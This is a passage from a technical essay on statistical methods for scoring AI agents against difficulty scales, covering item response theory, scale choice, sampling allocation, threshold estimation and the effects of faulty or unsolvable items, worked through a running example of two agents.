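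The simplest version takes the share of agents that fail. This can mislead when different agents attempt different instances, because an instance that only strong agents have tried will look easy. Item response theory deals with this by estimating difficulty and ability together. In the one-parameter logistic model, the probability that an agent solves an instance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

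where θ is the agent's ability and b is the difficulty of the instance. The probability is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 88% if it does so by two. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each instance:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When an agent's ability exceeds an instance's difficulty by one unit, its probability of success is 88% with a = 2 but only 62% with a = 0.5. Instances with high discrimination separate agents sharply, but only those whose abilities are close to b. A three-parameter model also includes a minimum success probability from guessing. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea with the units of chess ratings. It treats every attempt as a match between an agent and a test case, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

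Neither ability nor difficulty is known at the start. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a method by the statistician Allan Birnbaum that estimates them in alternation. It begins with rough estimates of ability, such as the number of instances each agent solved, and finds the difficulties that best fit the results. It then treats these difficulties as known and finds the best-fitting abilities. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

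The estimated difference in difficulty between two instances depends on the agents that solve only one of them. Suppose 100 agents attempt instances A and B. Forty solve only A and ten solve only B. The other fifty solve both or neither, so their results don't show which instance is harder. In the one-parameter model, the odds of 40 to 10, or 4 to 1, mean that B is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units harder than A.

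Choosing all abilities and difficulties together to make the results as probable as possible gives 2.77, exactly twice as much, and testing more agents does not reduce the error. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains that this happens because each new agent adds an unknown ability, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. Statisticians usually avoid the problem by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution or by comparing results only among agents with the same total score. The second method gives 1.39.

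### What invariance means and requires

The one-parameter model is also called the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Its supporters value it for what they call specific objectivity. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains that a comparison of two students should not depend on which items they answered, and a comparison of two items should not depend on which students answered them.

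The formula has this property because the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(θ − b). If two agents attempt the same instance, the difficulty b cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). An agent whose ability is one unit higher therefore has 2.7 times the other's odds on every instance.

Real agents need not conform to this property of the formula. On level 1 of the running example, agent X's odds of success are 19 to 1 and Y's are 7 to 3, so X's are about eight times as high. On level 4, X's odds are only a sixth of Y's. No pair of abilities in the one-parameter model fits both levels. The two-parameter model cannot fit them either, because with positive discriminations the abler agent is ahead on every instance. An evaluator who fits the one-parameter model anyway will find Y abler on the even pool and X abler on the pool with 300 extra easy instances, since this model ranks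 agents that took the same instances only by how many they solved. For these two agents, the ranking from item response theory therefore still depends on the difficulty mix, although the theory was supposed to remove that dependence.

Invariance also requires local independence, which can fail when two questions rely on the same obscure fact. Among equally able agents, those that solve one are then more likely to solve the other. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this can happen even with language models that remember nothing between questions.

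A single ability must also be enough to describe each agent. Paquin and Jain tested this on their benchmark by giving every language model one ability for science and mathematics and another for all other subjects. The two had a correlation of 0.965, so they were almost the same ability, but not quite. The difference was large enough that choosing the 50 best models by overall score left out about 22% of the top 50 for science and mathematics.

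The difficulty of an instance can depend even on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares difficulty estimates for the same questions in different languages. The rank correlation between the estimates in two languages averaged about 0.50 for school mathematics problems and 0.52 for general knowledge questions. An estimate therefore applies to a question in a particular language and cannot simply be carried over to its translation.

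### Why copies of one system can shift the estimates

A measure is population-dependent if its value for one agent changes when the evaluator adds other agents to the data. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say that all the quantities they estimate with item response theory are population-dependent. The problem is limited in human testing because nobody can add a thousand copies of one unusual pupil, but it is easy to add many copies of an AI system. This can even happen by accident when many developers adapt the same model.

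Suppose someone adds 30 copies of an odd system to the 100 agents above, and this system solves B but fails A. Now 40 agents solve only A and 40 solve only B, so the model estimates that the two instances are equally hard. With 150 copies, 160 agents solve only B, and the model estimates that A is 1.39 units harder than B.

The copies also change the estimates for other agents. Suppose agent P solved half of a set of instances like A, and agent Q solved half of a set like B. Each agent's ability equals the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Even though both agents' answers stay the same, Q's ability is 1.39 above P's without the copies, equal to P's with 30 copies, and 1.39 below P's with 150.

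Paquin and Jain, by contrast, consider redundant models harmless for the difficulty estimates. Their 1,000 language models came from a public leaderboard and included only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of model family and size. Their view is reasonable if the copies behave like the other models, because the copies then repeat existing evidence. In support, they split the 1,000 models into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of difficulties. But a random split puts copies of the same model in both halves, so this result shows that the estimates are precise for this population, not that another population would give the same ones.

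A similar problem arises with the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a model to average scores on whole benchmarks, warns that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight.

Difficulties fixed in advance have none of these problems. If difficulty is the number of objects in a memory test, an agent's area depends only on its own results, so the evaluator can compute it for a single agent. But nothing in the procedure corrects a badly chosen feature, whereas difficulties estimated from results at least reflect what some agents found hard.

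An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by estimating difficulties once from a reference group and then freezing them, so that new agents no longer affect the scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues add new questions similarly, by keeping the abilities of their reference models fixed and finding the difficulty that best fits those models' results on the new question. The choice of reference group still affects the scale, and if every member fails a question, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

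### A scale is a set of weights

The area depends on how wide the difficulty levels are, because every unit of difficulty has equal weight, but not on the mix of difficulties in the pool. Hernández-Orallo (2018) notes in *I.G* that changing the scale changes the area even if all instances stay in the same order, as they do on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the evaluator of X and Y replaces each difficulty h with log₂(1 + h). The boundaries between levels move from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 0, 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58. The agents' results stay the same, but the harder levels become narrower.

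| Level | Width before | Width after | Success rate of X | Success rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Area before** | | | **2.45** | **2.65** |
| **Area after** | | | **1.72** | **1.54** |

X now has the larger area. Level 1's share of the total weight has risen from 20% to 39%, and level 5's has fallen from 20% to 10%. Dividing each new area by the length of the new scale gives 66% for X and 59% for Y. To the nearest percent, these are the average success rates on the pool with 300 extra easy instances, so rescaling the axis has had the same effect as changing the difficulty mix.

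In general, if g(h) is the new difficulty of an instance whose old difficulty was h, the new area is

∫ s(h) · g′(h) dh,

where the slope g′(h) acts as the weight. For log₂(1 + h), the slope is six times as large at h = 0 as at h = 5.

Both kinds of scale occur in practice. Kt is the logarithm of a number of steps. If the five levels were units of Kt and the evaluator counted steps instead, the levels would have widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the areas would be 5.55 for X and 12.40 for Y. An evaluator who measures difficulty by human solving time faces the same choice between minutes and the logarithm of minutes.

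Sun, Yu and colleagues give an argument for equal weights that applies only once the evaluator has chosen a scale. Suppose an evaluator knows one agent's average lead over another across a scale from 0 to 1, but not where on the scale the lead occurs. With equal weights, the measured lead equals this average wherever it occurs. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that under any other weighting the measured lead may be smaller, so equal weights are the safest choice. But an average lead across a scale already counts every unit of that scale equally. The theorem therefore justifies equal weights both on the original scale, where Y has the average lead, and on the logarithmic one, where X has it.

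### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How meaningful the area under the curve is depends on which changes to the difficulty scale would be equally valid. An ordinal scale only ranks instances, for example as easy, medium and hard, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences have equal meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or the number of objects to remember, also has a natural zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

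| Scale | Permitted changes | What an evaluator can conclude from two areas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is larger, provided the curves do not cross |
| Interval | New unit, new zero | Which is larger and how the gap compares with other gaps |
| Ratio | New unit | Also how many times as large one is as the other |

A small example from *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* shows why averages on an ordinal scale are unsafe. One group scores 4, 4 and 4, and another scores 5, 4 and 1, so the first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.33. Changing the scores 1, 4 and 5 to 3, 100 and 200 keeps their order, but the means become 100 and 101, so the second group now has the higher mean.

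The economists Bond and Lang found the same problem in real data. They argue that test scores are ordinal, although other economists have largely treated equal differences in score as equal differences in achievement. In one survey of American children, the gap in test scores between Black and white pupils appeared to grow in the first school years. Plausible rescalings of the scores reversed that growth, and in a second survey they greatly reduced it.

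Supporters of the Rasch model claim that its difficulties form an interval scale. The scale's zero is arbitrary, since *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) notes that adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties leaves every prediction unchanged. This is a problem for the area, which has to be measured from some starting point. Suppose the evaluator of X and Y starts two units lower, and both agents keep their level-1 success rates on the easier instances there. X's area grows by 1.90 and Y's by 1.40, so X overtakes Y, 4.35 to 4.05. Moving the start is harmless only if both agents solve everything in the added part of the scale.

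The claim of equal intervals is more doubtful. With A = e^θ and B = e^b, the one-parameter formula becomes

P = A / (A + B).

This version makes the same predictions, but equal differences in b become equal ratios in B. No test results could show which scale has the true intervals. The model gives a reason to prefer b only if the evaluator has already decided that a given difference should always mean the same odds.

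### When the order of two agents survives every rescaling

If one agent's curve is at least as high as another's at every difficulty, and higher over some part of the scale, its area is larger on every scale that keeps the instances in the same order. This is because rescaling only changes the weight each difficulty gets in the area, just as changing the difficulty mix only changes the weights in the average success rate.

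If the curves cross, some rescaling will put either agent ahead. For X and Y, with level widths w₁ to w₅, X has the larger area whenever

0.25 · (w₁ + w₂) > 0.10 · w₃ + 0.30 · (w₄ + w₅).

The left side of the inequality is 0.50 and the right side is 0.70 with equal widths, but they are 0.40 and 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. An evaluator can use such an inequality to find how much a scale must be stretched to reverse a result, and then judge whether that scale is reasonably defensible.

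Ranking two agents by their 50% thresholds is safer than ranking them by area. Rescaling difficulty moves both thresholds but cannot change their order, as long as success falls steadily with difficulty. Y's threshold is above X's on both the original and logarithmic scales, even though X has the larger area on the logarithmic scale. The order is stable because the thresholds do not depend on how the agents do on much easier and much harder instances, which is where X and Y differ most.

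### Is difficulty relative to the agent?

A more basic objection is that an instance's difficulty depends on the agent. In the task with two panels of dots, all pairs of panels are about equally easy for a program that counts, but for the program that samples random points, a pair is hard when the dark areas are almost the same size. Hernández-Orallo similarly points out that two division programs can be equally short and, on the whole, equally fast, yet one may need far more steps than the other to compute 7674/2558. If each agent has its own order of difficulty, a common scale seems to impose one agent's order on all the others.

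No scale of difficulty can fit every agent perfectly, but a common scale can still be useful if it predicts which instances different agents will solve. An evaluator can test this by setting some instances aside, predicting an agent's results on them from their difficulty, and checking whether these predictions are better than using the agent's average success rate for every instance.

For X, predicting 49% for every instance gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while predicting the success rate at each difficulty level gives 0.096, a reduction of 62%. For Y, the error falls only from 0.249 to 0.226, a reduction of 9%. The scale therefore predicts X's results much better than Y's. Y may be erratic, or different instances may be hard for it, in which case another difficulty function would predict its results better. If difficulty doesn't predict an agent's success at all, the agent's curve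 is flat and the area under it equals the average success rate times the length of the scale, so the scale adds no information.

The C-test passed a check of this kind, since people succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose. This is evidence that a scale can apply to agents it was not fitted to, but it covers only letter series and people. How well a scale carries over from people to AI systems, or from one kind of AI system to another, has to be checked case by case.

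Good predictions can support a scale's ordering of instances, but they are much weaker evidence for its spacing. The five levels predict X's results exactly as well after the logarithmic change as before, although the change reverses the order of the areas. The choice of spacing therefore has to rest on what the unit means. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo prefers scales with an additive unit, such as one more object to remember. Many tests have no such unit. If the agents' curves cross on one of these tests, an evaluator can compute the areas on several defensible scales and report whether the order changes.

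## Estimating the curve and the area under it

An evaluator with a difficulty scale and a pool of instances can estimate an agent's area in a few simple steps. The evaluator must make several choices along the way, some of which can change which of two agents has the larger area.

### From test results to an area

The evaluator first chooses a range of difficulties, ideally from where the agent solves everything to where it solves nothing, because there is little to learn outside that range. If the agent certainly solves everything below difficulty 10, the test can start there, and the evaluator adds 10 to the area. In the C-test, the series at difficulty 1 and above difficulty 7 did little to distinguish between people, and Hernández-Orallo recommends concentrating the testing effort in between. If nobody knows where the curve ends, the evaluator can set a generous maximum. For a scale based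 on the length of the shortest adequate program, Hernández-Orallo suggested 200 bits, because finding a program of that length without prior knowledge is extremely hard.

The next step is to divide the range into levels. Narrower levels make each point on the curve noisier but hardly affect the precision of the area. If N instances cover a scale of length W evenly, the variance of the area is about W²/N times the average of s(1 − s), however many levels there are. If the 500 instances in the running example were divided into 50 levels of 10 instead of five levels of 100, the standard error of a single point could be as large as 0.16, but the standard error of X's area would still be about 0.07.

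With wide levels, the problem is instead that an uneven spread of instances within a level can bias the estimated area. Suppose X's success rate falls steadily from 80% at difficulty 2 to 20% at difficulty 3. If the instances in level 3 cover this interval evenly, X solves 50% of them. If they all lie between 2 and 2.5, X solves 65%, and the estimated area is 0.15 too large.

The evaluator then draws instances at random within each level and has the agent attempt them. If an AI system's answers vary between attempts, the evaluator can score an instance by averaging several attempts, but repeated attempts do not count as new instances. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times. The standard error of its success rate was 0.073 when they calculated it from the 20 task averages, but 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. The second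 figure is almost three times too small if the aim is to measure the agent's success on tasks of this kind in general.

Finally, the evaluator computes the area. The calculation of 2.45 for X and 2.65 for Y treated the curve as a row of bars, one for each level. An alternative is to join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the trapezoids below them. The trapezoid between difficulties h₁ and h₂ has the area

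(h₂ − h₁) · (s₁ + s₂) / 2.

The trapezoid rule is convenient when the instances have only a few exact difficulties, such as 2, 3, 5 and 8 objects in a memory test. With evenly spaced levels, the two methods give the same area if the evaluator extends the curve horizontally to both ends of the scale. An easy mistake is to apply the trapezoid rule only between the midpoints of the outermost levels, here 0.5 and 4.5. This leaves out half a level at each end and gives 1.98 for X and 2.15 for Y.

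### How precise the areas are

Since the evaluator samples each level separately, the variances of the levels add up. With one attempt at each of n instances per level, the standard error of the area is

√[Σ w² · s(1 − s) / n],

where w is the width of a level. With several attempts per instance, the variance of the instance averages replaces s(1 − s).

For X, the sum is (0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0) / 100 = 0.0048, so the standard error is 0.07. More than half of the variance comes from level 3, where X's results are least predictable. Y's results are unpredictable at every level, and its standard error is 0.11. The 95% intervals (±1.96 standard errors) are 2.31 to 2.59 for X and 2.44 to 2.86 for Y.

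If the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the areas is √(0.07² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.13. The 95% interval for Y's lead of 0.20 runs from −0.05 to 0.45, so the test does not establish that Y has the larger area. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 160 instances per level, or 800 in total. That is fewer than the 1,250 needed when each agent takes a random sample from the whole pool, because fixing the number of instances at each level removes chance variation in the difficulty mix.

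But X and Y attempted the same 500 instances, so their results may not be independent. If both agents tend to fail on the same instances, the standard error of the difference is smaller than calculated. In the extreme case, the agent with the lower success rate at each level solves only instances that the other also solves. The standard error is then 0.094, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38, which just excludes zero. An evaluator who kept the results for each instance can calculate the correct standard error by subtracting X's score from Y's on each one and using the variance of these differences.

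The formula is unreliable at levels where an agent solves every instance or none, because it gives an estimated variance of zero. X failed all 100 instances at level 5, but an agent with a true success rate of 3% would also fail 100 in a row about 5% of the time, so X's area could be about 0.03 larger. Bootstrap intervals have the same flaw. An evaluator computes them by repeatedly resampling each level's instances with replacement and recalculating the area, and resampling from 100 failures always gives 100 failures.

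### Where more instances help most

Equal numbers at each level are not always the best use of a limited budget. In survey statistics, the division that minimizes the variance has been known since the 1930s as Neyman allocation. Applied to the area, it makes the number of instances at each level proportional to

w · √[s(1 − s)].

Levels where the agent succeeds about half the time get the most instances, and levels where the outcome is nearly certain get few. For 500 instances, the result is as follows.

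| Level | Success rate of X | Best number of instances for X | Success rate of Y | Best number of instances for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 82 | 0.70 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 114 | 0.65 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 190 | 0.60 | 103 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 114 | 0.40 | 103 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 97 |

This lowers the standard error of X's area from 0.069 to 0.059, a level that would otherwise take almost 700 instances to reach. The gain is negligible for Y, and also for the difference between the two areas, even if the evaluator chooses the best allocation for estimating that difference.

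The allocation does not bias the area, because each level is still weighted by its width, but it distorts the raw share of instances solved. With the best allocation for X, the agent solves 57% of the 500 instances instead of 49%, because the test contains none from level 5.

If some instances take more resources than others, such as more running time, the evaluator divides the number of instances at each level by the square root of the resources needed per instance. An instance that needs four times the resources should therefore appear half as often as it otherwise would. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives this rule for estimating an average over a pool, with the size of each group in place of the level's width.

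The best allocation depends on the success rates the test is supposed to measure, so many evaluators run a small pilot first. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, samples 5% of each group of tasks and then distributes the rest of the budget according to the variances in that sample. This is reasonable for large groups, but 5% of a level with 100 instances is only five instances. At level 1, X would have a 77% chance of solving all five. The estimated variance would then be zero, so the evaluator would test no more instances there and record a success rate of 100%.

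*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof of concept from economics showing that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated allocation less efficient than an equal one.

Morikawa and colleagues found the same danger in simulations and in a replay of real data on online comments. Methods that relied on variances from a small pilot could have errors more than ten times as large as those of better methods. Their own method adds one instance at a time, at the level where the expected drop in variance is largest. It draws each level's variance at random from the values that are plausible given the results so far, so levels with few results are still sampled. On the real data, its mean squared error was roughly 7 to 14% lower than with equal numbers of instances at each level.

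Another precaution is to add a constant to every level's estimated standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* to estimate language models' average scores. They had a weaker model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used its consistency to guess the variance within each group. With 70 questions, their method had up to 28% less mean squared error than random sampling. They fixed the allocation before testing the stronger model, so the stronger model's results could not bias the estimate. Their constant of 0.75 is large compared with the highest possible standard deviation of 0.5, so if levels have equal width, none gets more than 1.67 times as many instances as another. Applied to X, this constant would give a standard error of 0.065, achieving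 about a third of the possible gain.

A similar calculation can help decide which questions to repeat. *Position* (2025) proposes running a language model a few times on every question and then using the remaining runs where its results vary most. This makes the average on the questions tested more precise, but again does not replace new instances.

Sampling equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level is a sensible default when little is known about an agent, because unequal numbers can improve the estimate only modestly and a misleading pilot can make it considerably worse.

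### The area as a mean threshold

There is another way to read the area if the curve falls from 1 to 0 without rising anywhere. Suppose the agent has a threshold T that varies at random between attempts, and it solves an instance whenever the difficulty is below T. Its success rate at difficulty h is then the probability that T is greater than h. An agent with a constant threshold of 3 has an area of 3, and averaging over all possible thresholds gives

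area = ∫ P(T > h) dh = mean of T.

The 50% threshold is the median of T, because T is above it half of the time.

If the curves of X and Y consist of bars, each drop in the success rate equals the share of thresholds at that difficulty. For example, X's rate drops from 90% to 50% at difficulty 2, so 40% of its thresholds are there. Y's rate has to drop to zero at difficulty 5, where the scale ends.

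| Threshold | Share for X | Share for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 30% |

The means are 2.45 for X and 2.65 for Y, the same as the areas. The evaluator can locate the medians more precisely by drawing straight lines between the midpoints of the levels, which gives 50% thresholds of 2.5 for X and 3.0 for Y. X's mean and median almost coincide because its thresholds are nearly symmetrical. Y's mean is well below its median because 30% of its thresholds are zero.

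The mean also depends on how high the highest thresholds are. If the 30% of Y's thresholds at difficulty 5 were at 10 instead, its mean would rise to 4.15, but its median would still be 3.0. The area is therefore better for an evaluator interested in occasional success on very hard instances, while the 50% threshold is safer if results at the hard end are unreliable.

The 50% threshold uses only the part of the curve near the crossing, so its standard error here is larger than that of the area, about 0.13 for X and 0.17 for Y. But the thresholds also differ by more than the areas do. Their difference of 0.5 is about 2.3 times its standard error, so these results support the claim that Y has the higher threshold more strongly than the claim that Y has the larger area.

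The thresholds need not correspond to anything inside the agent, and they can vary between kinds of task instead of between attempts. Suppose half of the instances at each difficulty level are arithmetic and half are crosswords, and an agent solves all arithmetic up to difficulty 4 and all crosswords up to difficulty 2. The area under its curve is 3, the mean of the two thresholds.

### The Spearman–Kärber method

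Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long used the same estimate. They might play tones of different loudness and record how often a listener hears them. The Spearman–Kärber method, which goes back to papers by Charles Spearman in 1908 and Kärber in 1931, estimates the listener's mean threshold without assuming a particular shape for the curve. For a curve that falls with difficulty, the formula is

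mean threshold = Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁) · (hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁) / 2.

The formula counts each drop in the success rate as a group of thresholds halfway between two neighbouring difficulties. If the evaluator places X's five success rates at the midpoints of the levels and assumes perfect success at difficulty 0, the formula gives 2.46. The trapezoid rule with the same starting point gives the same number, because the formula adds up the same area in horizontal instead of vertical strips.

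The method requires the experimenter to say where the curve reaches 0 and 1. *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, a study of how people judge the order of two stimuli, set these points at 225 milliseconds on either side of simultaneity in one experiment and 400 in another. Other values made little difference to the conclusions. An evaluator of AI systems can run the same check by moving the assumed end of the scale.

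Psychophysicists also usually pool the results from two neighbouring levels before applying the method if a listener does better at the harder one. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 instances at one level and 70 of 100 at the next, harder one. Pooling gives 65% at both levels and leaves the area unchanged. But if the agent solves 60 of 100 and then 30 of 40, pooling gives 64% at both, and the two levels contribute 1.29 to the area instead of 1.35. The area then depends on how many instances each level has, which the measure was meant to prevent. The area doesn't require a steadily falling curve, so the evaluator can skip pooling or weight the levels by width when pooling.

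Some reversals are real, since performance can rise to a peak and then fall, as Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*. Such a curve has an area but may cross 50% twice, and no distribution of thresholds can produce it. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for reversals across models on the same question. They ordered six language models from weakest to strongest overall, collected 20 answers from each model to every question, and tested whether success on each question fell along this order by more than chance would explain. With one family of models, they flagged 56% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 8% in the mathematics benchmark MATH. Because so many questions can contradict a common order of ability, dips in an agent's curve may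 also reflect something other than noise.

### Fitting a logistic curve

Instead of adding up bars, an evaluator can fit a smooth curve and compute the area below it. A common choice is the logistic curve

s(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(h − b))),

where b is the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time and a determines how steeply success falls. The area from difficulty 0 upwards is

ln(1 + exp(ab)) / a.

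For a steep curve, the area is almost equal to b, the difficulty at which the agent solves 50% of the instances. With b = 2, the area is 2.00 when a = 4 and 2.63 when a = 0.5. The flatter curve is symmetrical around difficulty 2, but the scale starts at 0, where the agent already fails 27% of the instances. The successes above difficulty 2 therefore add more to the area than the failures below it subtract. About 0.40 of the 2.63 lies beyond difficulty 5, where the agent solves at most 18% of the instances.

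The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. For X, this gives b = 2.45, a = 2.0 and an area of 2.45. For Y, it gives b = 2.80, a = 0.45 and an area of about 3.4. The fit has raised Y's lead from 0.2 to about 0.9 without any new results. Between difficulties 0 and 5, Y's fitted area is still 2.65. The other 0.7 comes from harder, untested instances, where the gradual decline in success is an assumption of the logistic formula.

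The two areas agree between 0 and 5 because a maximum-likelihood logistic fit always predicts the same total number of successes as the agent achieved. When the levels are evenly spaced and have equal numbers of instances, the area under the fitted curve within the tested range is therefore almost the same as the area of the bars, and fitting a curve makes the estimate hardly more precise.

A fitted curve is more useful when results are few or unevenly spread. For example, an adaptive test concentrates on instances near the agent's threshold and yields almost no results at other difficulty levels. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* argues that methods that assume no curve shape need too many trials for studies with few observations per person. It also reports one real data set that a parametric model described better than such methods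 did.

How accurately the curve estimates success rates at untested difficulty levels depends on the agent. If the evaluator tests X only at levels 3 and 4 and draws a logistic curve through the two success rates, the area is 2.50, close to the 2.45 from the full test. For Y, the same procedure predicts a success rate of 88% at level 1, where the true rate is 70%, and gives an area up to difficulty 5 of 2.88 instead of 2.65.

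*Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a psychophysics paper on tests of depth perception, notes that estimated thresholds are biased if the assumed curve does not match the person's own. Clinicians often have no time to estimate the slope of each patient's curve, so they use one fixed value for all patients.

Failures on very easy instances can also distort the fit. A steep logistic curve makes such failures extremely improbable, so even a few of them can flatten it considerably. A common remedy is to add a lapse rate λ, the share of instances the agent fails however easy they are:

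s(h) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(a(h − b))).

*Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the lapse rate λ vary between 0 and 10%, partly to allow for inattention in elderly people and neurological patients. Lapses shrink the area by a factor of 1 − λ, and b is no longer exactly the 50% threshold.

An evaluator who fits a curve can compare it with the bars at each level and repeat the calculation with other shapes. In one data set, *Random-effects psychophysics* found correlations about 5% lower after replacing the normal curve with an asymmetrical one.

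 that is a small effect, but the example of Y shows that the shape matters much more when part of the curve lies outside the tested range.

### Which instances represent a level

The area depends on which instances are chosen at each level, though not on how many. Suppose level 3 contains two kinds of task, and X solves 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. With equal numbers of both, X's success rate at this level is 50%, as in the running example. If the evaluator draws three easier tasks for every harder one, the rate rises to 70% and X's area rises from 2.45 to 2.65. This equals Y's area, provided that Y does equally well on both kinds. If level 3 had only one kind of task, X's area would be 2.85 with the easier kind or 2.05 with the harder kind.

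The difficulty scale, the number of instances and X's abilities are the same in all these cases. A larger sample would only estimate the success rate for the chosen mix more precisely. The standard error of 0.07 covers the randomness of drawing instances from that mix, but not uncertainty about whether the mix is right.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines the curve as an average over a distribution of tasks at each difficulty. It describes the measures it derives from the curve as stable when the distribution of tasks shifts. This is true if only the number of tasks at each difficulty changes, but not if the kinds of task at each difficulty change as well.

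The C-test gave every letter series of the same difficulty the same chance of selection, which was possible because there were finitely many series at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo points out that for tasks in which an agent acts on an environment, a single difficulty level may contain infinitely many tasks, so they cannot all be equally likely. One proposed solution is to give tasks with short descriptions more weight within each level. The weights then depend on the reference machine again, but the choice of machine no longer shifts weight between easy and hard levels. Another proposed solution is to choose at random among the finitely many programs of a given length and then pick a task that the chosen program solves.

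For practical tests, the evaluator could instead give each type of task equal weight or weight the types by how often they occur in real use. With equal weights, the evaluator must decide what counts as a separate type, since splitting one type into two doubles its influence. Weights from real use can differ between levels, so the evaluator needs usage data for each level.

The average success rate has the same weakness. On the even pool, changing the mix from equal numbers to three to one raises X's average from 49% to 53%. A scale on which instances of equal difficulty are equally hard for the agent would remove this weakness from both measures. Real scales fall short of that to varying degrees. For example, tasks that take people equally long can still differ in how hard they are for the agent.

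### Checking how much the selection matters

The simplest check is to split each level by task type and draw a separate curve for each type. If two types differ only at level 3, X has an area of 2.85 on one and 2.05 on the other. With 50 instances of each type, the gap of 80 percentage points at level 3 has a standard error of 6 points, so chance cannot explain it. Smaller gaps need more care, because an evaluator who compares many types at many levels will find some differences by chance.

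Once the types are known, the evaluator can decide in advance how many instances of each to draw. Drawing exactly 50 of each type at level 3 lowers the standard error of the area under X's curve from 0.069 to 0.056, because the mix no longer varies between samples.

A second check is to recompute the area on subsamples with a different composition. From the 100 instances at level 3, the evaluator could take 48 of the easier kind and 16 of the other, which would give an area of about 2.65. Random subsamples of the same size show how much the area varies by chance around 2.45. If changing the composition moves the area much more than random selection does, the evaluator should report the range of results and the rule that produced the main figure. A quick variant is to leave out one task type at a time, which shows whether a result depends on a single type.

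Many benchmarks also contain families of closely related instances, such as variations on one template. If an agent solves one member of a family, it is likely to solve the others too, so ten related instances provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Milletarì and Kundu note that their calculation for repeated attempts can be applied again at higher levels of grouping. With families of m instances each, the variance grows by the factor

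1 + (m − 1) · r,

where r is the correlation between an agent's results on two instances of the same family. For ten instances per family and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error of X's area rises from 0.07 to 0.12. In a bootstrap, the evaluator can allow for this by redrawing whole families instead of single instances.

These checks can only find differences between types of task that are in the pool. If level 3 contained only the type that X solves 90% of the time, every subsample would give an area close to 2.85, and the results would not show that another type was missing.

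## Unsolvable items, faulty items and guessing at the hard end of the scale

Unsolvable items lower the average success rate, but they need not affect the area under the curve. An item that no agent can pass has no finite difficulty, so the evaluator can place it beyond the end of the scale. The area only adds up success rates at finite difficulties, so it stays at 2.45 for X and 2.65 for Y whether the pool contains no unsolvable items or 9,500. This works only if the evaluator recognizes the unsolvable items, because one labelled with an ordinary difficulty counts as a failure at that level.

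### What mislabelled items do to the curve

If a share f(h) of the items at difficulty h is faulty and no agent passes them, the area shrinks by

∫ f(h) · s(h) dh.

If a tenth of the items at every level are faulty, X's area falls from 2.45 to 2.205 and Y's from 2.65 to 2.385. A perfect agent would score 4.5 rather than 5. The ratio between the two agents' areas stays the same, and an evaluator who knew the share of faulty items could recover the original areas by dividing by 0.9.

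Faulty items lower an agent's area most at levels where it would otherwise succeed, so an uneven spread of faults can change which agent has the larger area. If 100 faulty items are added to the 100 at level 5, Y's success rate there halves to 15% and its area falls from 2.65 to 2.50. X's area stays the same because it already fails every item at that level. With 200 faulty items at level 5 the two areas are equal, and with more than that X is ahead. If 100 faulty items are added to level 1 instead, X loses 0.475 and Y loses 0.35.

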